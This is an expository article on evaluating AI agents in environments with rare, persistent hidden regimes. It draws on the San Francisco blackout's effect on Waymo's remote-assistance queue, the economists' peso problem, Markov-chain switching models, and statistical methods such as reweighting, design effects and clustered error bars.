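# Evaluating AI agents in environments with hidden regimes that test suites rarely sample

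## What a hidden regime is and why test suites miss it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting on them. It may drive a taxi, trade shares or serve customers by operating other software. Developers usually estimate how well an agent works by averaging its scores on a test suite, which is a fixed collection of tasks or recorded situations with a rule for scoring each one. The average predicts later performance well only if the conditions in the suite resemble those the agent will meet. But conditions tend to come in long stretches, such as years of calm trading and then a crash, or years of steady electricity supply and then a blackout. A lasting condition of this kind is called a regime. If nobody recorded which regime held when, the regime is hidden, and a test suite may contain very little of it or none.

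### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had hundreds of cars on the streets. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the car also asks a remote human assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

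Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a later filing to California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual volume, and at 5:55 pm the company suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (Some news coverage, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.) Not all of those stops happened at dark signals, so dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate.

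*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a different account of the afternoon. It reports that firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm and found a Waymo car in the way, and that emergency dispatchers were calling the company's hotline from about 3 pm. A few stalled cars may well have looked routine to the company. The two accounts agree about the evening surge.

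The cars could handle a dark signal, but they stopped at so many because their requests for help queued up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 assistants are on duty and each request takes one minute, so they can clear 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, a car hardly waits, but if 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes, even though the cars are no worse at reading junctions. KQED reported that as of March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio is sensible as long as the cars need help at unrelated times.

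When a third of the city loses power for hours, the same observation and the same action lead to different results, which makes the outage a regime rather than just a rare event like a single dark traffic light. On an ordinary day, a car that stops at a dark light and asks for help gets a prompt answer. On the evening of 20 December, the same request could leave it standing in the junction. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, which is believable and explains why those outages gave so little warning of the problem.

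The regime was also hidden in a practical sense, because each car could detect the light in front of it but the software had no field for a power outage across the district. Waymo has since added one. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and cuts the number of requests. Waymo also gets a separate alert when requests about dead signals suddenly climb.

### Regimes, outliers and drift

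A regime is a condition of the environment that lasts for some time and changes how observations, actions or outcomes behave. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects what it observes or what its actions lead to. For a Waymo car, this includes the traffic lights, the other drivers and the queue at the remote-assistance desk. A visit is one unbroken stretch of time in a regime.

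An outlier is a strange observation that carries no information about the next one, such as a single mistyped share price or one traffic light with a blown fuse. A regime is defined by strange observations that occur next to each other, so shuffling the record into random order destroys it but leaves outliers intact.

Drift is slow change with no clear boundary, such as the growth of a fleet or shifts in how customers phrase their questions. It often goes in one direction, whereas regimes switch and can come back. Drift can also make a system more vulnerable to a later regime, as years of growth did to Waymo's fleet before the blackout. Waymo had set up its confirmation procedure during early deployment, when it had fewer cars, and admitted after the blackout that the procedure needed adjusting to the current scale.

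Crises are the obvious case of a regime. A market crash or a city-wide outage starts without notice and lasts for hours or months. Attacks differ because an adversary chooses when they start. Someone who plants hostile instructions in web pages that an agent reads will keep doing so for as long as it works, so the attack's duration depends partly on the agent's own weakness. Holidays are the mild case because their dates are known in advance and anyone who kept timestamps can label them afterwards, but a test suite drawn from logs of February to May still won't include Christmas.

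### A simple model of switching

The standard model of regimes that come and go is the Markov chain, in which the probability of the next regime depends only on the present one. With two regimes and a step of one hour, four numbers describe it completely. These are invented, but roughly the right size for large power cuts:

| | Next hour normal | Next hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| **Now normal** | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
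| **Now outage** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

This is the transition matrix. Each row adds up to 1, and the numbers on the diagonal are the persistences, the probabilities that a regime continues for one more step. If a regime has persistence p, a visit lasts exactly k steps with probability p^(k−1) × (1−p), so the mean visit is 1/(1−p) steps. In this example, an outage therefore lasts 10 hours on average, and a spell of normal service lasts 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

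The long-run regime share, the fraction of time spent in each regime, follows from a balance. Over a long period the chain must enter the outage as often as it leaves, so

share of normal × 0.0002 = share of outage × 0.1.

Since the two shares add up to 1, the outage share is 0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.1), or about 0.2%. The mean visit lengths give the same answer, 10 hours out of every 5,010.

Real regimes often don't have the constant switching probabilities assumed in the chain above. Holidays, for example, have fixed lengths. Economists who model interest rates often relax this assumption. Bekaert, Hodrick and Marshall (2001), in *Peso problem explanations for term structure anomalies*, used three regimes, let the switching probabilities depend on the current state of the economy, and ruled out jumps from the lowest-rate regime straight to the highest.

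A hidden Markov model (HMM) adds one layer. The chain runs out of sight, and at every step the current regime produces an observation from its own probability distribution. An observer sees only the observations. Here is a stretch of seven hours in which a car notes one traffic light per hour:

```
regime (unseen):   normal → normal → normal → outage → outage → outage → normal
                     ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓        ↓
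light (seen):       lit      lit      dark     dark     lit      dark     lit
```

The dark light in the third hour is a fault during normal service. The lit one in the fifth hour is in a district that still has power during the outage. No single observation settles which regime holds, but several together may. Suppose a light is dark 1 time in 500 in normal service and 1 time in 3 during an outage. Starting from the long-run outage share of 0.2%, one dark light raises the probability of an outage to about 25%, so an isolated fault is still more likely. A second dark light in the next hour raises it to about 98%. The model's numbers were given here, but statisticians can also estimate them from unlabelled logs, which is harder.

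### Where an average goes wrong

Every task happens in exactly one regime, so any average splits up by regime:

**average score = sum over regimes of (regime share × regime-conditional score)**

The regime-conditional score is the agent's expected performance in a particular regime. If the score is an average over tasks, the regime's share must also be measured in tasks. This is easy to get wrong because crises change the workload. San Francisco's emergency line took 3,978 calls on the day of the blackout, compared with a daily average of 2,785, according to SFMTA. One such day in a year would account for 0.39% of the calls, although it is only 0.27% of the days.

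Take a driving agent that crosses 99.9% of junctions without a long stop in normal service and 80% during an outage, with shares of 99.8% and 0.2%. Its true average is 0.998 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.80, or 99.86%. A test suite has shares and scores of its own, and its error splits in two:

suite average − true average = Σ (suite share − true share) × true score + Σ suite share × (suite score − true score)

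Sampling regimes in the wrong proportions is the least harmful fault. If engineers make outage junctions a fifth of the suite, the agent's average falls to 95.9%, which understates its performance. Anyone who knows the true proportions can correct this by reweighting the results.

Reweighting cannot correct a wrong score. A suite could contain the correct proportion of outage junctions but present each one alone to one car with an assistant standing by. The agent might pass 99.5% of them when its pass rate in a real outage is 80%. The suite would appear to cover the regime, but its result for the regime would be wrong. The San Francisco case ought to make people worry about this error, since a long record of crossing dark signals successfully would produce it.

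A suite can also leave the term out altogether. Its share for the outage is then zero, so that regime adds nothing to the second sum, and no result in the suite reveals the gap. The reported average is 99.9%, only 0.04 percentage points too high, even though the agent gets stuck at one junction in five during the outage.

### Why suites miss regimes

Test suites miss outages partly because outages are rare, but more because they persist. Suppose a developer builds a suite from three months of logs, or 2,190 hours, that begin in normal service. If 0.2% of hours were outages, scattered independently over the year, the logs would miss them all only about 1% of the time. Under the Markov chain above, which has the same share of outage hours but clusters them together, the chance of seeing no outage is 0.9998 multiplied by itself 2,190 times, or about 65%. Most teams that sampled this way would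 therefore conclude, in good faith, that outages do not happen.

Developers also have a decent reason to prefer short, recent windows, because drift makes old data misleading. Discarding logs from three years ago removes obsolete prices and discontinued products, which makes the suite more faithful to normal conditions. But it may also remove the last crisis, which can make the suite useless for testing agents under abnormal conditions.

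Logs are also least complete during the events that matter most. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the Saturday before. It warns that interruptions to its own transit service are "very significantly undercounted", because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. Controllers mentioned other incidents aloud that nobody logged. SFMTA has an interest in the dispute because it wants stricter rules for these fleets, but its explanation is plausible for any organisation under strain. Suspending a service also reduces the data available. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped its rides, so a test suite sampled from passenger trips would include little from those two hours.

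Finally, most suites pose their tasks one at a time. This keeps the runs independent and easy to repeat, but it misses failures that occur only when many copies of an agent need the same thing at once. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written in the days after the blackout, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing such a jam is hard for a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Smith also suggested, explicitly as speculation, that poor handling of excess requests could make delays grow beyond what the shortage of assistants alone would cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. If so, single-car tests could not have found it, and only a test of the whole fleet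 together with its support staff could have.

### The peso problem

Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s. Mexico held the peso at a fixed rate to the dollar, but traders thought it might devalue and priced contracts for future pesos below the official rate. The rate held month after month, so the traders' forecasts were too low until Mexico devalued in August 1976. A researcher whose data ended in July would have found that the forecasts were always too low, and might have concluded that the market was irrational.

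Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, credits Kenneth Rogoff with first noticing the effect, in connection with peso futures. Obstfeld credits Stephen Salant and Dale Henderson with the first theoretical analysis of a problem of this type, in a study of gold prices under the threat of government intervention. The usual citation for Rogoff is a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Essays on Expectations and Exchange Rate Volatility*, which Rogoff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates to February 1980. Two months later, the name appeared in the title of a journal article, *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*. In it, Krasker (1980) used the example of the German hyperinflation to argue that a small probability of a large change can invalidate the standard tests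 of forward market efficiency.

The share-times-score identity applies here too. Suppose that each month has a 2% chance of a 40% devaluation and that otherwise nothing happens. The correct forecast is 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−40%), a fall of 0.8%. That forecast is too pessimistic by 0.8 percentage points in every month without a devaluation, and about 62% of two-year records contain no devaluation. Obstfeld describes data from such records as "conditioned on the non-occurrence of that event".

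Lewis (1991), in *Was There a "Peso Problem" in the U.S. Term Structure of Interest Rates*, applied the idea to the years 1979 to 1982, when the US Federal Reserve let interest rates swing widely and investors suspected that it would soon go back to controlling them. In the model, investors forecast rates under each policy and weight each forecast by the probability of that policy. Their combined forecast looks biased as long as the Fed has not returned to the old policy. The bias disappears when there are enough observations covering both policies.

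This can happen even when the sample includes the regime. Bekaert and colleagues define a peso problem as one that arises whenever the frequencies of states in a sample differ substantially from their true probabilities and so distort the inference. That definition covers states sampled in the wrong proportion as well as states missing from the sample.

A missing crisis usually makes a fragile agent look reliable, which is the opposite of the peso case, where the missing devaluation made sensible traders look foolish. The agent's developers also have less evidence to work with than the economists had. Traders with money at stake had priced a possible devaluation into peso futures before it happened, but an agent's logs from normal service contain no comparable signal.

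The idea can also be abused, since an unseen regime can be used to explain away almost any result. Bekaert and colleagues guarded against this by making their unseen regime specific. US short-term rates in their data never rose above 16.3%, but rates above 19% had occurred in Italy, Japan and Australia, so they estimated the regimes from seven countries together, on the strong assumption that all seven drew from the same distribution. They then tested whether the resulting peso problem was large enough to explain why US data seemed to refute a textbook theory of long-term interest rates. Accounting for it considerably weakened the evidence against the theory, but the theory still failed.

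## Choosing which performance figure to estimate

An operator who asks how good an agent is may want to know how many tasks it will complete in a year, how it will cope with the next blackout, or whether one bad week could bankrupt the business. An agent that ranks first on one of these measures can rank last on another. Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. It helps to choose the estimand before collecting data, because results that answer one question may not answer another.

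| Figure | Formula | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| **Long-run average** | Σ w_r × s_r | Which agent to use for many tasks whose failures cost about the same |
| **Expected cost per task** | Σ w_r × (1 − s_r) × c_r | Which agent to use when failures cost more in some regimes |
| **Regime-conditional score** | s_r | Which agent to run, or whether to call in people, in a regime the operator can recognise |
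| **Worst-regime score** | smallest s_r | Whether to release an agent when nobody knows the shares |
| **Loss during the switch** | Σ (s_settled − s_k), over the first d tasks | Whether a faster alarm is worth its price |
| **Path outcome** | probability of a stated event during a whole run | How much money or spare capacity to hold in reserve |

Here w_r is the share of tasks in regime r, s_r is the agent's success rate there, and c_r is the cost of a failure there. In the fifth row, s_k is the success rate on the kth task after the regime changes, and s_settled is the rate once the agent has adapted, which takes d tasks.

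### Two agents and a crisis

Take two agents with invented scores. Agent A succeeds on 96% of calm tasks and 40% of crisis tasks, and agent B on 92% and 80%. If q is the share of tasks that fall in a crisis, their long-run averages are

A: 0.96 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q = 0.96 − 0.56q

B: 0.92 × (1 − q) + 0.80 × q = 0.92 − 0.12q

A and B have equal averages when 0.04 = 0.44q, or q ≈ 9.1%. A has the better average below that crisis share, and B does above it. At a crisis share of 5%, A scores 93.2% and B 91.4%.

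Real rankings flip in the same way. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right stored skill for an agent. One method led when a certain type of query had no weight in the average, and a different method led when that type had half the weight or more, although no method's predictions changed.

A's lead of 1.8 points also treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose a failure costs 1 unit in calm conditions and 10 in a crisis. At a 5% crisis share, the expected cost per task is

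A: 0.95 × 0.04 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.60 × 10 = 0.338

B: 0.95 × 0.08 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 10 = 0.176

B's failures do about half as much damage, so B is the better choice despite its lower average. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the factor of ten, since at this share B does less damage as soon as a crisis failure is more than 1.9 times as damaging as a calm one. For most agents, it would be odd to assume that the two kinds of failure are equally damaging anyway. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones.

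An operator who can tell which regime holds can run A in calm conditions and B in a crisis. This gives an average of 95.2% and a cost of 0.138 per task, which beats either agent alone. The regime-conditional scores are the figures to use for this decision. But because the regime is hidden, the operator will sometimes run the wrong agent.

### Restating a score for a different mix

A tester who has only a suite's individual results can reweight them to fit a different mix of regimes. Suppose half of a suite's tasks are crisis tasks and the rest are calm, and agent A scores 68% overall and agent B 86%. *Change is Hard* (2023), a study of how classifiers perform on different subgroups, uses a similar equal-weight average, which it calls "adjusted accuracy". An equal-weight average is good at exposing a weak regime, but as a forecast it is right only for a world that spends half its time in crisis.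 To restate the scores for a 5% crisis share, the tester multiplies each crisis result by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each calm result by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, then averages them. This gives 93.2% for A and 91.4% for B. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that running more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

The method fails if the suite contains no crisis tasks, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reweighting to compare ways of running an agent, and limits its results to the types of task already in the benchmark.

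Reweighting also makes the strong assumption that the regime-conditional scores stay fixed when the shares change. Suppose each crisis lasts 20 tasks, and B succeeds on 60% of the first five and about 87% of the other 15, which averages to its 80% crisis score. If crises come four times as often but last five tasks each, the crisis share is still 5%, but B's crisis score falls to 60% because each crisis ends before its success rate rises. Waymo's queue of help requests is another example, since the same power cut would produce a longer queue with a larger fleet.

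B's slow start during the switch causes 5 × (0.867 − 0.60), or about 1.3, extra failures per long crisis. An alarm that lets B adapt immediately could prevent at most that many.

The new shares also have to come from somewhere. Software engineers call the distribution of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile, and Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for each share instead of a single number. If m of the M tasks in a usage log fall in a regime, the expected share lies between

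m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s is the weight given to prior belief, measured in imaginary tasks. The lower end puts none of the imaginary tasks in the regime and the upper end puts all of them there. With 8 crisis tasks in a log of 100, and s set to 2, the range is 7.8% to 9.8%. The break-even share of 9.1% lies inside it, so this log cannot show which agent has the better average. Even that range is too narrow if all eight crisis tasks came from a single visit, because the formula counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

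Uncertainty about each regime's share can matter less than uncertainty from the test evidence. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three language models that voted on which hazard statements apply to a chemical. They assumed that 20% of the substances would be of the simpler type, with one hazard statement each. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the range for the system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the uncertainty came from the test evidence on the models.

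### Why the order of failures matters

None of the averages above depends on the order of successes and failures, but that order can matter a lot to a business. Suppose an operator gives its agent tasks in batches of ten and loses its contract if five or more tasks in one batch fail. The crisis share is still 5%.

| Chance of losing the contract, per batch | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisis tasks fall at random** | 0.03% | 0.08% |
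| **Each batch falls wholly in one regime** | 4.2% | 0.2% |

Both rows have the same success rates, shares and averages. A is the safer agent if crisis tasks arrive independently, but if they arrive together, A is about 19 times as likely as B to lose the contract in a given batch. An evaluator can't tell which agent is safer from the averages, or even from the regime-conditional scores and shares, without knowing how long the regimes last.

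For a related problem, investors use a standard measure called maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a running peak to a later low. It is the largest value of M_t − X_t over the whole record, where X_t is an account's value at time t and M_t is its highest value up to then. *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (2015) contrasts it with common measures such as volatility, which do not depend on the order of gains and losses. *Drawdown* (2014) compares the average size of the worst drawdowns in US shares with serial correlation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the last. Drawdown size had a correlation of 0.75 with serial correlation, compared with 0.47 for volatility. A measure of this kind will therefore pick up persistent bad conditions that volatility partly misses.

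Averages are even less informative when gains and losses multiply. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats an example from Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The mean wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round, and almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their wealth.

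Benchmarks in which agents run simulated businesses treat ruin differently. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an agent manages a company's finances month by month, and the run ends with a score of zero if the cash balance falls below zero. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had each of 18 models run online shops for five simulated years. It included bankrupt runs in each model's mean final assets but also scored solvency separately, which is sensible because a few very profitable years could otherwise hide a bankruptcy.

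The chance of ruin also depends on the agent's reserves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, reports how often each agent survives, when it goes bankrupt and how deep its losses get. Agents that started with $50,000 and had no operating costs all survived. With $100 and regular costs, GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in two of only four sessions. A probability of ruin means little unless the tester also states the agent's starting reserves.

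### What robustness ratios measure

Instead of a separate score for each regime, some researchers report how much of its normal performance an agent keeps under difficult conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from Princeton University, define fault robustness as

min(accuracy with faults / baseline accuracy, 1).

Faults here are failures such as timeouts and error messages from the agent's tools. Two more ratios use a different numerator. One uses accuracy after changes to the environment, such as different date formats, and the other uses accuracy after the instructions are reworded. These three ratios are among twelve measures, which also cover consistency, predictability and safety.

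The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing and other tools, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail.

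Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to both faults and changed environments, but rewording the instructions hurt some models much more than others. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle real technical failures well but have trouble with changes in phrasing.

The faults were very short, though, which probably explains part of this. Each tool call had an independent 20% chance of a fault. The published procedure then makes up to three recovery attempts, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so only about 2.1% of calls end in a fault that reaches the agent. The test therefore includes occasional isolated faults, but no widespread outage like the San Francisco blackout.

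Agents scored much lower in an experiment where most faults lasted. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected a mix of faults from public bug reports into agents' tools. About 91% of the mix was permanent, meaning that once a fault began, it hit every later call of the same kind. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a ratio of 0.40. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of persistence, because the models, tasks and faults all differ from Princeton's, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were not permanent. Bug reports also over-represent lasting faults. Even so, a ratio near 1 for brief faults is poor evidence that an agent would cope with a long outage.

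A ratio from a realistic crisis would still leave out the baseline success rate, which an operator needs. A's crisis ratio is 0.40/0.96 = 0.42 and B's is 0.80/0.92 = 0.87, but an agent that succeeds on half its tasks in both regimes would get a perfect 1, although B beats it in both. Rabanser and colleagues divide by the baseline to measure reliability separately from capability, and they recommend reporting the ratio alongside accuracy.

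The long-run average also depends on the regime's share. If the figure in a crisis is R times the baseline and crises make up a share q of tasks, the average is baseline × (1 − q + q × R), which nobody can calculate without q. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no fixed distribution of demands from which to take q. That is fair for a general assistant that might meet any website or request, but less convincing for an agent that handles refunds for one airline, because its operator can log the tasks and at least put a range on the shares.

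### Average or worst regime

The average is the right figure when an agent does many tasks, failures cost about the same, each regime's share of tasks is reasonably well known, and the operator can tolerate a period of frequent failures. If costs differ but can still be added up, expected cost is the right figure. The worst-regime score is misleading in these cases because it ignores how rare the regime is. An agent that succeeds on 81% of tasks in both regimes would score one point higher than B in its worst regime, but it would fail 19% of calm tasks where B fails 8%. At a 5% crisis share, its expected cost per task would be 0.276, compared with 0.176 for B, even with crisis failures costing ten times as much as calm ones.

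Worst-regime scores are also easy to get wrong, because they usually rest on the least data and the lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low. Xu and colleagues therefore search for weak spots on one set of tasks and check them on another. In one of their experiments, a more elaborate way of running an agent beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks but had no advantage on the other 40.

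Estimating performance in the worst regime makes the most sense when the regimes' shares are unknown or an adversary can choose them. As long as the agents' scores within each regime hold, B's average cannot fall below 80% under any mix of calm and crisis, whereas A's could fall to 40%. Worst-regime performance is also the better figure when a failure does harm that later successes cannot make up for. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. A worst-regime score covers only regimes that someone has identified and tested, but *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) extends the idea to the worst group of at least a stated size, whether or not anyone has labelled it.

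Often the operator doesn't need to know the crisis share exactly. If a failure in a crisis does ten times as much harm as a failure in calm conditions, B has lower expected harm than A at any crisis share above about 1%, so an operator who knows only that the share is between 2% and 10% can choose B. A developer whose customers face different conditions should publish a separate score for each regime, so that each customer can apply their own shares and estimates of harm. Customers who could be ruined by a run of failures will also need the results in chronological order.

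## Counting how many visits to each regime the data holds

Scoring each regime separately requires data from each regime, and the number of tasks in a log is a poor measure of how much data there is. The San Francisco blackout produced 1,593 long stops, but they are evidence about only one outage, with one cause, one set of dark streets and one overloaded help desk. The next outage might start at night or in a district with few cars, and the agent could perform quite differently.

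### Why one crash counts for so little

Suppose a crash lasts 70 trading days and an agent sells all its shares in the first week. The agent will beat the market on most of the remaining days for the same reason. If prices had rebounded in the second week, the same decision would have cost it money on most of those days. The 70 daily results therefore mostly reflect one decision, which could have been good judgment or luck.

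Statisticians measure this repetition with the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. If every visit supplies m results, and any two results from the same visit have correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. With 70 days and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 35.5, so the crash provides about as much information as two independent observations. With ρ = 0.1, it provides as much as about nine, and even a longer crash could never provide more than 1/ρ, or ten.

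The effective sample size depends on what the evaluator is measuring. How often an agent sends badly formatted orders probably depends little on which crash it is in, so 70 days may count as nearly 70 observations of that rate. The same days count as far fewer observations of profit, which depends more on the particular crash.

Running more agents through the same crash doesn't help much either, because they tend to do the same things. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe a 21-day tournament in which 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. When they calculate uncertainty intervals for their main findings, they group results by day instead of counting every trade as separate evidence, but even a day is too small a unit if a regime lasts for weeks.

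### Why new seeds add no regimes

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Rerunning an agent with a new seed changes the agent's random choices but replays the same history.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six language models through three periods of the US stock market, for a total of 91 runs. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so reruns are worth having. But only one of the three periods was chosen for its crash, in early 2020, when the market lost a third of its value in 23 trading days. Wang calls a year's return "one draw from one market", and all the runs over the 2020 period went through the same crash.

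The same limit applies to much larger experiments. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a software repair benchmark and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the tester picked. These runs measure seed noise well, but they don't show how the scores would change under other conditions.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of variation for small agents that search for objects on grid maps. The variance formula in that study has one term for differences between maps, and adding seeds does not shrink it. With visits in place of maps, and simplified for an agent that is already trained, the formula becomes

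variance of the crisis score = V_visit / v + V_run / (v × s),

where v is the number of visits, s is the number of runs on each visit, V_visit is the variance between crises and V_run is the variance between runs of the same crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's score has a standard deviation of 6 points from one crisis to the next and 4 points from one run to the next. One run on one crisis then has a standard error of 7.2 points. A hundred runs on the same crisis reduce it only to 6.0, while single runs on four different crises reduce it to 3.6.

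An evaluator can estimate V_run from how much runs differ within each visit. The variance of the visit averages equals V_visit + V_run/s, so subtracting V_run/s leaves V_visit. One visit gives only one average, so V_visit can't be estimated. With two visits, and assuming normally distributed averages, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of the averages runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the estimate.

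Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had this problem with three groups in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, which studied agents that write notes to themselves and read them back later. They ran five models in each of several simulated worlds. Differences between worlds seemed to explain 2.0% of the variance when there were three worlds and 68.8% when there were nine. The nine-world figure gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.688, or 3.75, so their 45 runs held about as much information as 12 independent runs.

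Comparing two agents on the same visits is easier, because any difficulty they share in a crisis cancels out. With 44 worlds, Chen and colleagues found design effects of about 3.6 for average scores but only 1.14 to 1.47 for paired comparisons. One agent may still suit one kind of crisis and the other agent another, so a claim about which will do better in the next crisis still needs data from several crises.

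Readers should also check what a seed controls, because new seeds add visits if the simulator draws a new history for each one. In the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, each seed determined the simulated world.

### The variance of an observed regime share

Persistence also makes it hard to measure how common a regime is. Let Z_t equal 1 on a crisis day and 0 otherwise, so that the observed crisis share is the average of Z_t over n days, and let π be the true share. If the days were independent, the variance of the observed share would be π(1−π)/n.

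In a two-state Markov chain the days are not independent. Let α be the daily probability of entering a crisis and β the probability of leaving one. Define λ = 1 − α − β, which is the same as the sum of the two persistences minus one. If the probability of a crisis today is π + d, then tomorrow it is

(π + d)(1 − β) + (1 − π − d)α = π + λd.

Any departure d from the long-run share therefore shrinks by a factor of λ each day. If today is known to be a crisis day, d starts at 1 − π, and the probability of a crisis k days later is π + (1 − π)λ^k, so two days k apart have a correlation of λ^k.

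The variance of an average adds up the covariances of all pairs of days. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the general formula, which here becomes

variance = π(1−π)/n × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) λ^k], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

If the record is much longer than the time the correlation takes to fade, the k/n term hardly matters. The remaining series adds up to λ/(1−λ), which leaves

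**variance ≈ π(1−π)/n × (1+λ)/(1−λ).**

Mizera, Pang and Yuan (2015), in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)*, derive the same result and use it to decide how long to run simulations of cell biology.

### A worked example with 1.6 crises

Alzahrani (2026) built a synthetic stock market to audit the parts of a trading agent, and published the market's exact switching probabilities in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*. Crises take up 4.79% of days. Each crisis day has a 0.978 probability of being followed by another, so a crisis lasts about 45 trading days on average. A record of 1,500 days, or about six years of trading, should contain about 72 crisis days (1,500 × 0.0479), which amounts to only about 1.6 visits (72 / 45).

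The market has three regimes (bull, stagnation and crisis), but merging the first two gives a good approximation. The daily probability of entering a crisis must be about 0.0011 to produce a crisis share of 4.79%. Then λ is 0.978 + 0.9989 − 1, or 0.9769, and the variance factor is 1.9769/0.0231, or about 86.

| Over 1,500 days | Days treated as independent | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard error of the crisis share** | 0.55 points | 5.1 points |
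| **Effective sample size** | 1,500 days | about 18 days |

Alzahrani reports that one 1,500-day path contained 66 crisis days, close to the expected 72. The standard error is about 76 days, which is larger than the expected count, so the close match was partly luck. Estimating the share of crisis days to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 37,500 days, or 149 years of trading.

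Many records would contain no crisis. A record of n days that starts outside a crisis has a (1 − 0.0011)^n chance of containing none, which is about 19% for 1,500 days and 76% for a 252-day trading year. Just over half of the 1,500-day records would contain at most one crisis.

Mizera and colleagues warn that merging states usually produces a process that is not exactly a Markov chain. In this market a crisis is about four times as likely to start from stagnation as from a bull market, so merging those two states loses some information. The effect is small, since the full three-state chain gives a variance factor of about 88 instead of 86 and a 20% chance of no crisis over 1,500 days. Ignoring the k/n term matters more for short records. Including it makes the two-state factor about 83 for 1,500 days and 71 for a single year.

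### Error bars that treat visits as clusters

If an evaluator can date the visits, the natural way to calculate an error bar for a regime-conditional score is to treat each visit as a cluster, a group of results that may be correlated with one another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. The formula can be written as

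standard error = (1/n) × √[Σ over clusters of (sum of the cluster's deviations from the overall mean)²].

The error bar grows when results in a cluster move together, because their deviations add up, but stays about the same when the results are unrelated and their deviations tend to cancel. In Miller's tests of Anthropic models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on one reading benchmark, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another.

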